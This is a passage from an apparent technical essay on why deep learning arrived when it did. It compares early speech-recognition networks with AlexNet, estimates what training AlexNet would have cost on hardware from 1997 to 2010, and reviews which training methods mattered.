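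Microsoft tried something similar two years later. In *Project Adam*, Chilimbi, Suzue and colleagues (2014) trained a network of AlexNet's type on 62 ordinary servers without graphics cards, using only ImageNet's labelled images. After ten days, it classified 29.8% of images correctly in the 22,000-category task. They report that Google's network had needed 2,000 machines for a week to reach 13.6%. By that account, Google used over 20 times as many machine-days for less than half the accuracy, and Microsoft's network passed Google's accuracy after one day.

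Microsoft's network had 2 billion connections, about twice as many as Google's, but size explains only part of the gap. A smaller version with 1.1 billion connections still reached 24%, and it had far fewer separate weights because it was convolutional. Chilimbi and colleagues partly credit letting machines update the weights without waiting for one another, which improved accuracy on handwritten digits. But Google's system did this too, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. The design of the network and the altered training images are more likely reasons. Chilimbi and colleagues knew from AlexNet what to build, and with that knowledge they didn't need graphics cards or a thousand machines.

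## Speech recognition, where deep learning won earlier

Deep networks succeeded in speech recognition one to three years before they did in vision, depending on which result one counts. This is what one would expect if a shortage of labelled data had held back vision, because speech researchers had been collecting transcribed recordings for years. Geoffrey Hinton's group at Toronto also worked on speech before AlexNet, using Nvidia cards and related methods.

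### Where the network went in a speech recogniser

A speech recogniser in 2009 cut the sound into overlapping 25-millisecond frames, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds. It described each frame by 39 numbers that measured the strength of different frequencies and how that strength was changing. A hidden Markov model (HMM) represented each word as a chain of speech sounds, called phones, and each phone as three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. A Gaussian mixture model (GMM), which describes the typical frames of a state as a blend of bell curves, scored how well each frame fitted each state. The recogniser then searched for the words that best explained all the frames, allowing for how likely those words were to follow one another.

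The neural network replaced only the GMM. It took 11 neighbouring frames, or 429 numbers, and gave the probability of each state for the middle frame. The HMM needs the probability of the frame given the state, so the recogniser divides each output by how common that state is in the training frames. Suppose the network gives silence a probability of 0.6 and a state of the sound "t" 0.2, but silence makes up 40% of the training frames and the "t" state only 1%. The scores are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and 0.2/0.01 = 20, so the frame is much better evidence for "t" than for silence.

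People transcribed the speech, and an existing GMM recogniser assigned each frame to a state, so nobody had to label the frames by hand. One transcribed hour gives 360,000 labelled frames, and 24 hours give 8.6 million, seven times the number of AlexNet's training images. However, a network learns less from each frame than from each photograph, because neighbouring frames are much more alike than two photographs.

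Researchers first combined neural networks with HMMs in the late 1980s and early 1990s. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) explains that neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms of the time could handle many hidden layers and large amounts of data. Networks with one hidden layer didn't outperform GMMs by enough to replace them.

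### From single sounds to telephone calls

*Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, a 2009 workshop paper by Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton, used TIMIT, a small benchmark with 462 training speakers. They pre-trained their network as a deep belief network and then trained it with back-propagation. The best version had four hidden layers of 2,048 neurons, a fifth of 128, and about 14 million weights. On one GPU of an Nvidia Tesla S1070, a pass through the data took about 5 minutes in pre-training and 13 in back-propagation. The network's phone error rate was 23.0%, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier method.

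That was a modest gain, and at about the same time another group got a similar one by improving a GMM system. But TIMIT was small enough for the Toronto group to try many designs, and they found that the exact number and size of the layers mattered little. This made it easier to move on to larger tasks, where each trial took a lot of computation.

George Dahl took the method to Microsoft as an intern. *Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition with Context-Dependent DBN-HMMs* (Dahl, Yu and colleagues, 2011) describes networks trained on 24 hours of recordings of people asking their phones for businesses and places. The best network had five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons and about 19 million weights. It got 30.4% of the test sentences wrong, compared with 36.2% for the best GMM system. Training took about four days on a Tesla C1060 GPU, which was about 30 times as fast as the CPU, so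 it would have taken about four months on the CPU.

Switching to the neural network with the same 24 hours of audio reduced errors far more than giving the old method almost 90 times as much. A simpler GMM system got 39.6% of the sentences wrong after training on the 24 hours and 37.1% after training on 2,100 hours, though some of the extra transcripts were wrong because they relied on users confirming the recogniser's guess.

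The most convincing result came on Switchboard, a public collection of telephone conversations. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, cut the word error rate from 27.4% to 18.5%. Their network had seven hidden layers of 2,048 neurons each and 45 million weights in total, and they trained it on 309 hours of speech. Chen, Eversole and colleagues (2012), in *Pipelined Back-Propagation for Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, report that back-propagation for a network of this size took 5.4 days on one GPU. That doesn't include the second round of training, on improved frame labels, that Seide and colleagues also used.

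Hinton and colleagues wrote their 2012 paper jointly, as researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. It brings together results on five large tasks.

| Task | Hours of training audio | GMM error | Deep network error | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard telephone calls | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Microsoft voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
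| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

The voice search figures are sentence error rates, and the others are word error rates. Google trained its GMM on much more audio than its neural network, so that comparison favours the GMM. The networks made fewer errors on all five tasks, though the size of the gain has no clear relation to the hours of training audio.

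### What produced the gains

Hinton and colleagues concluded that most of the gain came from using neighbouring frames and predicting "triphone" states. A triphone is a phone together with the sounds on either side, which affect how it sounds. An "a" after "c", for example, sounds different from an "a" after "m". Earlier networks had usually predicted the states of single phones, and there are fewer than 200 such states.

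In the voice search experiments, whether the network beat the best GMM depended on what it predicted. On the development set, recordings kept aside for tuning, a pre-trained network with three hidden layers got 64.2% of sentences right when it predicted single-phone states and 69.6% when it predicted triphone states, compared with 65.5% for the best GMM. Researchers had long assumed that a network could not handle thousands of triphone states, according to *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Seide and Li, 2012), a short summary with the same title as the 2011 paper.

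They could have tested that assumption without a GPU. Dahl and colleagues found that a network with one hidden layer and no pre-training got 68.0% of the development sentences right, already better than the GMM. It had about an eighth of the five-layer network's weights, so by their timings, training it would have taken roughly two hours on the GPU or under three days on the CPU. Part of the improvement in speech was therefore delayed by a lack of know-how.

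The Switchboard results show what depth added.

| System | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| GMM | 27.4% |
| One hidden layer, one frame | 29.4% |
| One hidden layer, 11 frames | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers, pre-trained | 19.6% |
| The same, after improving the frame labels | 18.6% |
| The same, after removing the smallest weights | 18.5% |

Using neighbouring frames cut the error by 3.7 points, and going from one hidden layer to seven, with almost the same number of weights, cut it by 6.1. Depth seems to have mattered more here than the joint paper's conclusion implies. The shallow network would have improved only slightly on the GMM, much like the networks of the 1990s.

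Yu and colleagues name pre-training as one of two key enablers, along with affordable parallel computing. The joint paper, which Yu also co-wrote, gives it a smaller role. On Switchboard, pre-training reduced the word error rate by less than one point, and by even less in networks with five or more hidden layers. On TIMIT, a six-layer network had an error of 22.4% with pre-training and 23.4% without it. Even without pre-training, the network did better than the 24.4% that Mohamed and colleagues had set out to beat.

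A follow-up on voice search compared labelled and unlabelled audio. Adding about 24 hours of unlabelled recordings to the pre-training raised sentence accuracy from 69.6% to 69.8%. Adding the same recordings with labels to the back-propagation stage raised it to 71.7%. Hinton and colleagues concluded that training from random starting weights worked much better than people had thought, if labels were plentiful and the starting weights were scaled carefully. Pre-training still helped, and they expected it to help most for languages with little transcribed speech.

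They also credit the early successes of pre-training with reviving interest in deep networks for speech. Pre-training thus gave people a reason to train deep networks, even though they didn't need it once they had enough labeled data.

### How much less computing speech needed

Deep learning may have succeeded earlier in speech simply because it required less computation there, which weakens the case for labelled data. A speech network takes 429 numbers as input, compared with 150,528 for AlexNet, but it has to learn from far more examples.

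The estimates below assume six operations per weight per frame for back-propagation and ten for pre-training. The estimates for the two telephone networks use Chen and colleagues' training times and an effective speed of about 500 billion operations per second, calculated from the time their cards needed for 24 hours of speech.

| Network | Weights | Estimated operations | Compared with one AlexNet run |
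|---|---|---|---|
| Voice search, 24 hours | 19 million | 6 × 10^16 | 0.1 |
| Switchboard, 309 hours, first round | 45 million | 2.3 × 10^17 | 0.4 |
| Google voice input, 5,870 hours | 41 million | 1.1 × 10^18 | 1.7 |
| Telephone calls, 2,000 hours | 156 million | 2.5 × 10^18 | 4 |

The early wins needed less computing than AlexNet, but the later networks needed more. The largest took Chen and colleagues 59 days to train on a single GPU. They called training time a major roadblock, although they recalled that a few weeks had been normal for speech models only a few years before. GMM training was easy to spread over hundreds of machines, but deep network training spent too much time sending weight updates between them. Chen and colleagues made training 3.3 times as fast by using four GPUs in one server.

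The early speech networks needed so much less arithmetic that this alone could explain speech's lead, even if data made no difference. If computing power per euro grew 100- to 1,000-fold per decade, as Cireşan's group estimated, a task that needs a tenth of the arithmetic becomes affordable three to five years sooner, and one that needs 0.4 times as much, one to two years sooner. The voice search paper and the Switchboard result both appeared in 2011, only about a year before AlexNet.

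Deep learning was also easier to adopt in speech recognition than in vision. A laboratory could replace the GMM with a neural network, keep the rest of its recogniser and measure the difference on its usual test, whereas AlexNet replaced nearly everything the leading vision groups had built.

### When deep learning took over

Besides Cireşan's networks, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* cites speech recognition in an appendix as evidence that deep learning began before AlexNet. Deng, Yu and Hinton, who organised a 2009 speech workshop, had already proposed that the field would need deep networks. By 2012, four leading laboratories had published their shared view that such networks worked better. The appendix gives a range of 2009 to 2012 for the start of deep learning and uses 2010.

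This is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because the workshop's organisers and the four laboratories were the people developing the method. It is a better guide to when they became convinced than to when others did. The exact year also matters little for the study's main purpose, measuring how fast the computing used in training was growing. The doubling time is 5.6 months counting from 2010 and 5.7 months counting from 2012.

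The age of the speech data is more useful for judging AlexNet. The recordings in the broadcast news task came from 1996 and 1997, and the public tests of telephone speech dated from 2000 and 2003, but deep networks did not win on them until about 2011. Labelled data alone was therefore not enough in speech, where researchers still lacked computing power and know-how about network outputs and depth. If ImageNet had existed in 2003, vision researchers would probably have had to wait for much the same things, and their network would have needed more arithmetic than the first successful ones in speech.

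## What training AlexNet would have cost on older machines

Whether an older machine could have trained the finished AlexNet is largely a matter of arithmetic, since the number of operations and the machines' advertised speeds are known fairly well. It is harder to estimate how much of that speed a real program could use.

### Counting the operations

Each of the 290,400 output values of AlexNet's first layer is a sum of 363 products, one for each weight in a filter. Computing them takes about 105 million multiplications and almost as many additions. Some sources count a multiplication and its addition as one operation and others as two, so published figures for the same network can differ by a factor of two. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) counts them separately and lists 211 million operations for the first layer.

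For the whole network, *Hardware for Machine Learning* (2016) gives 724 million multiply-adds per image, 666 million of them in the convolutional layers. Counted separately, that is 1.45 billion floating-point operations (FLOP). The backward pass takes about twice as much again, so training on an image costs three times the forward pass:

1.45 × 10^9 FLOP × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 images × 90 passes = 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP

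OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a study of how much computing went into well-known AI systems, reaches the same total this way. The documentation for an operation-counting program on PyPI, a repository of Python software, gives 1.43 billion FLOP per forward pass for a slightly different version of the network.

The textbook estimate of 6.5 × 10^17 is about 40% higher, probably because it doesn't account for the network being split between two cards. In the original network, the filters in three layers take input only from the previous layer's outputs on the same card, which halves the arithmetic in those layers. Without this restriction, AlexNet would need about 1.1 billion multiply-adds per image.

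A GTX 580 has a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which it reaches only when all its arithmetic units are busy. Two of them at peak would finish the run in 1.7 days. The real run took five to six days, so the cards worked at about 30% of their peak and spent the rest of the time waiting for data or for each other. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015) reports that a later program took 75 hours to train AlexNet on one Titan X, a newer Nvidia card. That is 29% of the card's peak, using OpenAI's figure of 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

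### The same run on machines from 1997 to 2010

The next table applies this calculation to older machines, on the assumption that a good program could use 30% of a graphics card's peak speed, as Krizhevsky's did, and 17% of an ordinary processor's, the figure OpenAI usually uses. The 17% figure is also used for the two supercomputers. ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, simulated nuclear weapons, and the Earth Simulator, in Yokohama, modelled the climate. Prices and peak speeds are approximate.

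| Machine | Year | Price when new | Memory | Peak, billion FLOP/s | Assumed share of peak | One AlexNet run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium 4, 3 GHz | 2004 | $200 (chip only) | 1 GB in a typical PC | 12 | 17% | 7 years |
| GeForce 6800 Ultra | 2004 | $500 | 256 MB | 51 | 30% | 1 year |
| GeForce 8800 GTX | 2006 | $600 | 768 MB | 346 | 30% | 52 days |
| GeForce GTX 280 | 2008 | $650 | 1 GB | 622 | 30% | 29 days |
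| Two GeForce GTX 580s | 2010 | $1,000 | 6 GB | 3,160 | about 30% (actual) | 5 to 6 days (actual) |
| ASCI Red | 1997 | $50 million | 600 GB | 1,800 | 17% | 18 days |
| Earth Simulator | 2002 | $400 million | 10 TB | 41,000 | 17% | 19 hours |

By these figures, a government laboratory could have trained AlexNet in 1997, fifteen years early, if it had used its largest computer for nothing else for a few weeks. That estimate is probably optimistic, because ASCI Red had about 9,000 processors and training updates AlexNet's weights after every 128 images. About 70 processors would have had to share the work on each image and then wait for all the others to finish. If this had reduced the useful share of the machine's computing power to 3%, training would have taken more than three months.

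The big change for a university group came between 2004 and 2006, when the time AlexNet would have needed on one gaming card fell from a year to seven weeks. That is long but not unheard of, since the largest of the early speech networks trained for 59 days on a single GPU.

The figures in the assumed share of peak column are the least certain. Measured speeds support 30% for the GTX 280. The Stanford group's largest restricted Boltzmann machine ran at about 260 billion FLOP/s on that card, or 42% of its peak, although large matrix products are easier to run efficiently than convolutions. The same group's dual-core CPU reached between 7% and 24% of its own peak, so 17% is reasonable for ordinary processors.

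The assumption of 30% of peak speed is far too optimistic for the 2004 card, the GeForce 6800 Ultra. Microsoft's digit-recognition network, with 1,000 hidden neurons, trained on it at about 1.4 billion FLOP/s, less than 3% of peak. At that rate, AlexNet would have taken more than ten years to train. Training in batches would have helped, but nobody showed that a pixel-shader program could get anywhere near 30% while training a network, so a year is the best case for 2004.

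### Fitting the network into memory

A fast enough card might still have had too little memory. Besides the weights, training has to store a gradient for each weight (the direction in which to correct it) and a momentum value (a running average of past corrections, used to smooth AlexNet's learning). The backward pass also needs every neuron's output for every image in the batch, and it produces an error signal for each output. At four bytes per number, the memory required is as follows.

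| Stored during training | Numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 61 million | 244 MB |
| Gradients | 61 million | 244 MB |
| Momentum | 61 million | 244 MB |
| Neuron outputs and error signals, 128 images | 166 million | 670 MB |
| Total | 350 million | 1.4 GB |

The real program used about 2 GB on each of its two cards, because it also kept intermediate results and working copies. A programmer short of memory could process the batch of 128 images in eight groups of 16 and add up the gradients before changing the weights. This gives the same result and shrinks the last item to about 80 MB. Adding the gradients directly into the momentum values avoids storing them separately. With both changes, the program needs at least about 570 MB.

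| Card | Memory | Cards needed for the 2012 program (4 GB) | Cards needed at the bare minimum (0.57 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce 6800 Ultra | 256 MB | 16 | 3 |
| GeForce 8800 GTX | 768 MB | 6 | 1 |
| GeForce GTX 280 | 1 GB | 4 | 1 |

The 2006 card could therefore hold AlexNet, with little room to spare. In 2009 the Stanford group fitted a network with more weights than AlexNet on a single GTX 280.

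Even the 2004 card might have been usable with help from the CPU. The fully connected layers contain 58.6 million of the 61 million weights but account for only 8% of the arithmetic. The CPU could have processed them from the PC's main memory, leaving the card with the convolutional layers, whose weights, gradients and momentum take up less than 30 MB. For each image, the card would have sent 9,216 numbers to the CPU and received as many error signals back, which even the slow connections of 2004 could handle. Under the assumptions above, the card's share of the work would have taken about eleven months and the CPU's seven. If each had to wait for the other, one run would have taken a year and a half.

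Limited memory would have made the programming harder and the run slower, but it wouldn't have ruled out training a network of AlexNet's size on consumer hardware after 2006. Disk space was even less of a problem, because the 27 GB of training images would have fitted on an ordinary hard disk in 2004.

### A network trained on 196 Pentium IIIs

One group trained a neural network on a comparable scale long before AlexNet. *92c/MFlops/s, Ultra-Large-Scale Neural-Network Training on a PIII Cluster* (2019), a paper from 2000 that went online much later, describes a cluster of 196 Pentium III processors that cost $150,913, which a well-funded university department could afford. The group used it to train a network with about 1.7 million weights to recognise printed Japanese characters from 9 million training examples. The cluster's measured speed during training averaged 163 billion FLOP/s.

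At that speed, AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17 operations would have taken 33 days in 2000. This estimate leaves out communication, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that computing power did not hold AlexNet back.

The processors each worked on different images and then had to combine their gradients. Combining 6.6 MB of gradients took 4.9 seconds. The cluster could have processed about 77,000 character images in that time, so it must have processed far more than that between corrections to the weights. AlexNet's gradients are 37 times as large, so combining them would have taken about three minutes, while computing a batch of 128 images would have taken 3.4 seconds. With 840,000 corrections, combining the gradients alone would have taken almost five years.

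There were two possible ways around this. The machines could have exchanged gradients only for the convolutional layers and divided the fully connected layers among themselves. Each correction would then have needed about seven seconds of communication, and a run would have taken at least 100 days. Alternatively, they could have used batches of about 7,000 images, so that computation and communication took equally long and a run lasted a little over two months. But larger batches give the network fewer corrections per pass through the data, and it may learn less unless someone finds new settings that compensate. OpenAI lists huge batches among the methods that expanded parallel training in 2016 and 2017, years after AlexNet.

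Someone with today's knowledge could probably have trained AlexNet on this cluster in two to four months. People in 2000 would first have had to discover how to train it, and each attempt would have taken that long.

### One run or sixty

Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining AlexNet, long enough for his two GPUs to complete about 66 full training runs. He surely stopped some runs early and tried some ideas on smaller problems, but he may also have used other machines. A fair guess is that he used as much computation as 60 full runs, or 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP.

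| Machine | Runs one machine can finish in a year | Machines needed for sixty runs in a year | Price of the cards or chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium 4 (2004) | 0 | 440 | $88,000 |
| GeForce 6800 Ultra (2004) | 1 | 59 | $30,000 |
| GeForce 8800 GTX (2006) | 7 | 9 | $5,400 |
| GeForce GTX 280 (2008) | 12 | 5 | $3,250 |
| Two GeForce GTX 580s (2010) | 66 | 1 pair | $1,000 |
| ASCI Red (1997) | 20 | 3 | $150 million |

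The prices exclude the computers needed to run the cards. From the end of 2006, nine gaming cards could have done sixty runs in a year. A programme of 300 runs in the same time would have needed 45 cards, for about $27,000. A laboratory that believed the result was worth having could have paid for the cards out of an ordinary grant.

Nine 8800 GTX cards could have tested nine designs side by side, but each test would still have taken seven weeks, and researchers usually choose the next design after seeing how the last one did. They would have had seven rounds of trial and correction in a year, compared with 66 on Krizhevsky's pair of cards. In 2004 they would have had one round a year at most, however many cards they bought, unless they could make several cards work on the same network.

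Code quality mattered at least as much as the age of the card. The GTX 580's peak speed was 4.6 times that of the 8800 GTX, while Krizhevsky's program was about 6 to 14 times as fast as Cireşan's on the same card, by the operation count used here. If a group in 2006 had used its cards only as efficiently as Cireşan did five years later, one AlexNet run would have taken between ten months and two years. The seven-week estimate for 2006 hardware therefore assumes programming skill that few people in machine learning had even in 2011.

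OpenAI finds that the computing used in well-known results doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, roughly in line with the growth in chip speed. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* puts the doubling time before 2010 at about 20 months. If we count back from AlexNet at these rates, training it in 2004 would have taken 16 to 28 times as much computing as the trend suggests for that year.

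The supercomputers show that such a run was possible, but it would have been very unusual. OpenAI suggests that growth before 2012 was slowed both by the limits of the machines and by how much people were willing to spend on larger experiments. Its figures for those years are meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten, and they can't separate the two explanations.

### How much later methods would have saved

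These times are for AlexNet as it was in 2012. Researchers have since found ways to get the same accuracy with much less computing. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained newer networks on the ImageNet contest images and recorded how much computing each had used when it first matched AlexNet. Their target was a top-5 error of 20.9%, which their own copy of AlexNet reached when tested on one crop from the center of each image.

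| Network | Year | Passes through the images | Multiply-adds per image | Saving compared with AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 billion | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 billion | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 billion | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 billion | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 billion | 44× |

The savings came in two ways. GoogLeNet needed more arithmetic per image than AlexNet but learned from far fewer passes, while ShuffleNet saved mainly by doing less arithmetic on each image. (The study's totals are labelled as teraflop/s-days, but they only fit its own formula as units of 10^15 operations, with each multiply-add counted once. The ratios are unaffected.)

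With a 44-fold saving in computation, a run would take eight days instead of a year on the GeForce 6800 Ultra, little more than one day on the 8800 GTX, and two months on the Pentium 4. The saving would be smaller in practice, because the newer networks do fewer calculations with each number they fetch from memory and would probably use a smaller share of a card's peak speed.

The factor also depends on which point counts as the end of AlexNet's training. Hernandez and Brown found that their copy was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of the 90 passes. Counting only those passes reduces the saving from a factor of 44 to a factor of 30. Someone with an old card and the finished design could also have stopped there and saved almost a third of the time without any new ideas.

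### Why the savings were out of reach in 2006

These numbers show how little computing the task requires for someone who already knows the best methods. Hernandez and Brown credit most of the gain to sparser layers, better-chosen network sizes, automatic searches for good designs, and two inventions from 2015. The inventions were batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer to keep them in a convenient range, and residual connections, which let a signal skip some layers. When they tried to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalisation, it didn't learn at all, so even someone who had thought of ShuffleNet's layers in 2006 might have concluded that the idea was useless.

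Finding such methods took far more computing than they save in a single run. The 44-fold figure includes only the final run of each network. Part of EfficientNet's advantage comes from an automatic design search, in which a program tries many networks and keeps the best. OpenAI estimates that one early search of this kind, which trained 12,800 small networks, took 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. That is as much computing as 4,000 AlexNet runs, which would take more than 500 years on one 8800 GTX.

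Some methods also save computation only after the network has been trained. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* describes how to remove eight ninths of AlexNet's weights without losing accuracy, which cuts the arithmetic for recognising an image to a third. But the method starts from a fully trained AlexNet, and the pruned network then needed another 173 hours of training, more than twice as long as the original training run.

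With only the methods of 2006, reaching AlexNet's accuracy would have taken more compute than AlexNet used. Hernandez and Brown note that their measurements start in 2012 and so miss whatever compute AlexNet saved compared with earlier systems. They don't put a figure on that saving, but they suggest that matching the first system to achieve something new by simply enlarging its predecessors may take 100 times as much compute or more. This is a guess, based partly on other tasks such as the game of Go. If a factor of 100 is even roughly right for AlexNet, enlarging an older type of network to match it would have taken 5 × 10^19 FLOP, or 14 years on an 8800 GTX at the usual 30% utilization.

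### What recent studies add about computing and discovery

Newer research on language models casts doubt on whether a single factor like 44 can describe progress in methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that better methods made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations from a small modern model and measured how much more computing it needed. The innovations they tested reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten, and other published results accounted for less than another factor of ten.

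Most of the missing progress seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the usual network for text before it. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the switch to the Transformer and one other change explain most of a 3,360-fold saving. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 22,000-fold estimate, finds the argument plausible but notes that it extrapolates by a factor of about 100,000.

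Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small language models with the methods and text collections of different years. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better text reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training settings reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Better data can't explain the savings Hernandez and Brown found since AlexNet, because they trained every network on the same ImageNet photographs. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by a factor of up to 61 in the computing they need for the same ability, so the existence of an efficient method is a poor guide to what a particular laboratory can do.

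These studies concern text rather than photographs, and most of their experiments are small by current standards. But their scale, roughly 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP, includes AlexNet's, and the finding about the Transformer suggests that slow computers could have delayed know-how as well as training. If a method's advantage grows with the size of the experiment, people with small machines will see little or no advantage. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing make such methods harder to discover as well as harder to use. A researcher in 2004 who could train only a small convolutional network on small images had little chance of seeing how much better a large one would do on photographs, and so had little reason to run a computer for a year to find out.

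## Which training methods were needed, and when they were known

By 2012, researchers had published every major method in AlexNet except dropout, most of them years earlier. Missing know-how could still have contributed to the delay, because it can take decades to discover what a published method is good for, and nobody knew in advance which combination would work on a million photographs. Retraining the network without a method is one way to measure what that method contributed.

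### The methods and their dates

The table lists the methods behind AlexNet, the year each was first published, and the year good evidence first appeared that it helped networks of this kind.

| Method | First published | First good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network trained by back-propagation | 1989 | 1989, on handwritten digits |
| Starting weights scaled to the number of inputs | 1989 | 2010, in deep networks |
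| Max pooling | About 1990 | 2010, on photographs of toys |
| Shifted or distorted training images | 1990s | By 2003, on handwritten digits |
| Rectified neurons | 1969 | 2009 to 2011, on small datasets |
| Dropout | July 2012 | July 2012, on digits, speech and photographs |

Max pooling was known about twenty years before AlexNet. A Japanese group used it for speech in 1990. Ranzato, Huang and colleagues applied it to images in 2007 in *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Feature Hierarchies with Applications to Object Recognition*, pooling the outputs of filters learned without labels. In 2010, a group in Bonn compared it directly with averaging.

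Rectified neurons took even longer to catch on. Kunihiko Fukushima used them in a model of vision in 1969, but he did not train it with back-propagation. Three papers revived them between 2009 and 2011. In 2009, Jarrett and colleagues at New York University reported good results on Caltech-101 with the absolute value of tanh. Nair and Hinton used the ReLU itself in restricted Boltzmann machines in 2010, and in 2011 Glorot, Bordes and Bengio found that deep networks of ReLUs could learn well from labels without pre-training. Krizhevsky and colleagues point out that overfitting was the main problem in the 2009 work because Caltech-101 is so small, whereas they used ReLUs to fit a large training set faster.

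### Why saturated neurons stop learning

Call a neuron's weighted sum z and its activation function f. Back-propagation gives each neuron an error signal δ, which measures how much a small change in z would change the network's final error. For neuron j,

δ_j = f′(z_j) × Σ_k w_kj δ_k

where the sum runs over the neurons k in the next layer, w_kj is the weight from j to k, and f′ is the slope of the activation function. The gradient for a weight leading into neuron j is δ_j times the input that the weight multiplies. If the slope is close to zero, that weight hardly changes, and the neuron passes almost no error signal to the layers below.

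The slopes of the three common functions are:

- sigmoid: f′ = f(1 − f)
- tanh: f′ = 1 − f²
- ReLU: f′ = 1 if z is positive, 0 if it is negative

| z | Sigmoid slope | Tanh slope | ReLU slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.786 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.0002 | 1 |
| −3 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0 |

The sigmoid shrinks the signal everywhere. Tanh barely shrinks it near zero, which is how Cireşan could train deep networks with tanh, but the function flattens quickly away from zero. In a chain of five tanh neurons that all have z = 3, the slopes multiply to about 10^−10, compared with 1 for five active ReLUs.

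A neuron with a ReLU can't learn if its z is negative for every training image, because its slope is then always zero. Krizhevsky and colleagues guarded against this by adding a constant, initially 1, to the neurons' sums in most layers, so that enough of the sums were positive at first.

The weights in the formula matter too. If a neuron has n inputs and its weights have standard deviation σ, each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by roughly nσ², ignoring the activation function. The signal dies out over many layers if this number is well below 1 and explodes if it is well above. The same happens to the error signal on the way back, with the number of outputs in place of the number of inputs. In 2010 Glorot and Bengio proposed a compromise between the two:

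σ = √(2 / (n_in + n_out))

For AlexNet's layers this gives values from about 0.012 to 0.026. Krizhevsky and colleagues used 0.01 in every layer, so they evidently didn't follow the formula. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, July 2012) reports that the same group tried different variances until one worked, usually within a few attempts.

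A later test suggests that setting AlexNet's starting weights by hand did not reduce its accuracy. *Data-dependent Initializations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) compared several calculated ways of setting the starting weights in CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. After full training, they all reached similar accuracy, with the original hand-picked values slightly ahead. The theory of initialisation was therefore useful, but AlexNet could have been built without it.

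### What AlexNet's designers tested

Krizhevsky and colleagues compared ReLU with tanh on CIFAR-10, using a four-layer network without regularization. They chose the learning rate separately for each version to make it learn as fast as possible. The ReLU network reached 25% training error in a sixth of the passes through the data that the tanh network needed.

Krizhevsky and his coauthors wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using saturating neurons, such as tanh units. If tanh had slowed AlexNet's training by the same factor of six as in their test, one run would have taken more than a month, and Krizhevsky could have finished about 11 runs in a year instead of 66. But the test measured only how quickly a network fits its training images, not how well a tanh network would classify new images after longer training.

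The table gives the measured increase in ImageNet error, in percentage points, from leaving out each of the design's smaller features.

| Change | First-guess error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a middle convolutional layer | About 2 | Not given |
| One card, with half the filters in most convolutional layers | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Judging each test image from one cutout instead of ten | 1.5 | 1.3 |
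| No normalisation between neighbouring filters | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| No variation of the training images' colours | More than 1 | Not given |
| Pooling areas that don't overlap | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The normalisation in the fourth row divides each neuron's output by a number that grows with the outputs of neighbouring filters at the same position, so a strong response from one filter reduces the outputs of its neighbours.

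None of these features decided the contest. The four top-5 figures add up to 4.0 points. On the 2010 contest images, which most of these tests used, AlexNet's top-5 error was 17.0%. If the effects simply add up, its error without any of the four features would have been about 21%, still below the best earlier published result of 25.7%.

The paper has no comparable figures for the three methods it presents as most important. According to the paper, the network overfit substantially without dropout, and the group would have had to use much smaller networks without the shifted and mirrored images. The only evidence it gives for ReLU is the CIFAR-10 test.

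### Later tests on ImageNet

Four years later, Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, filled some of these gaps. They trained CaffeNet on the 1.2 million contest images dozens of times, changing one thing at a time. They used images 128 pixels wide and halved the two large fully connected layers so that each run took about a day on one graphics card. They checked that the smaller images didn't change the ranking of three well-known networks. The accuracies are for the network's first guess.

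| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU, max pooling) | 47.1% |
| Tanh | 40.1% |
| No activation function | 38.9% |
| Sigmoid | Did not learn |
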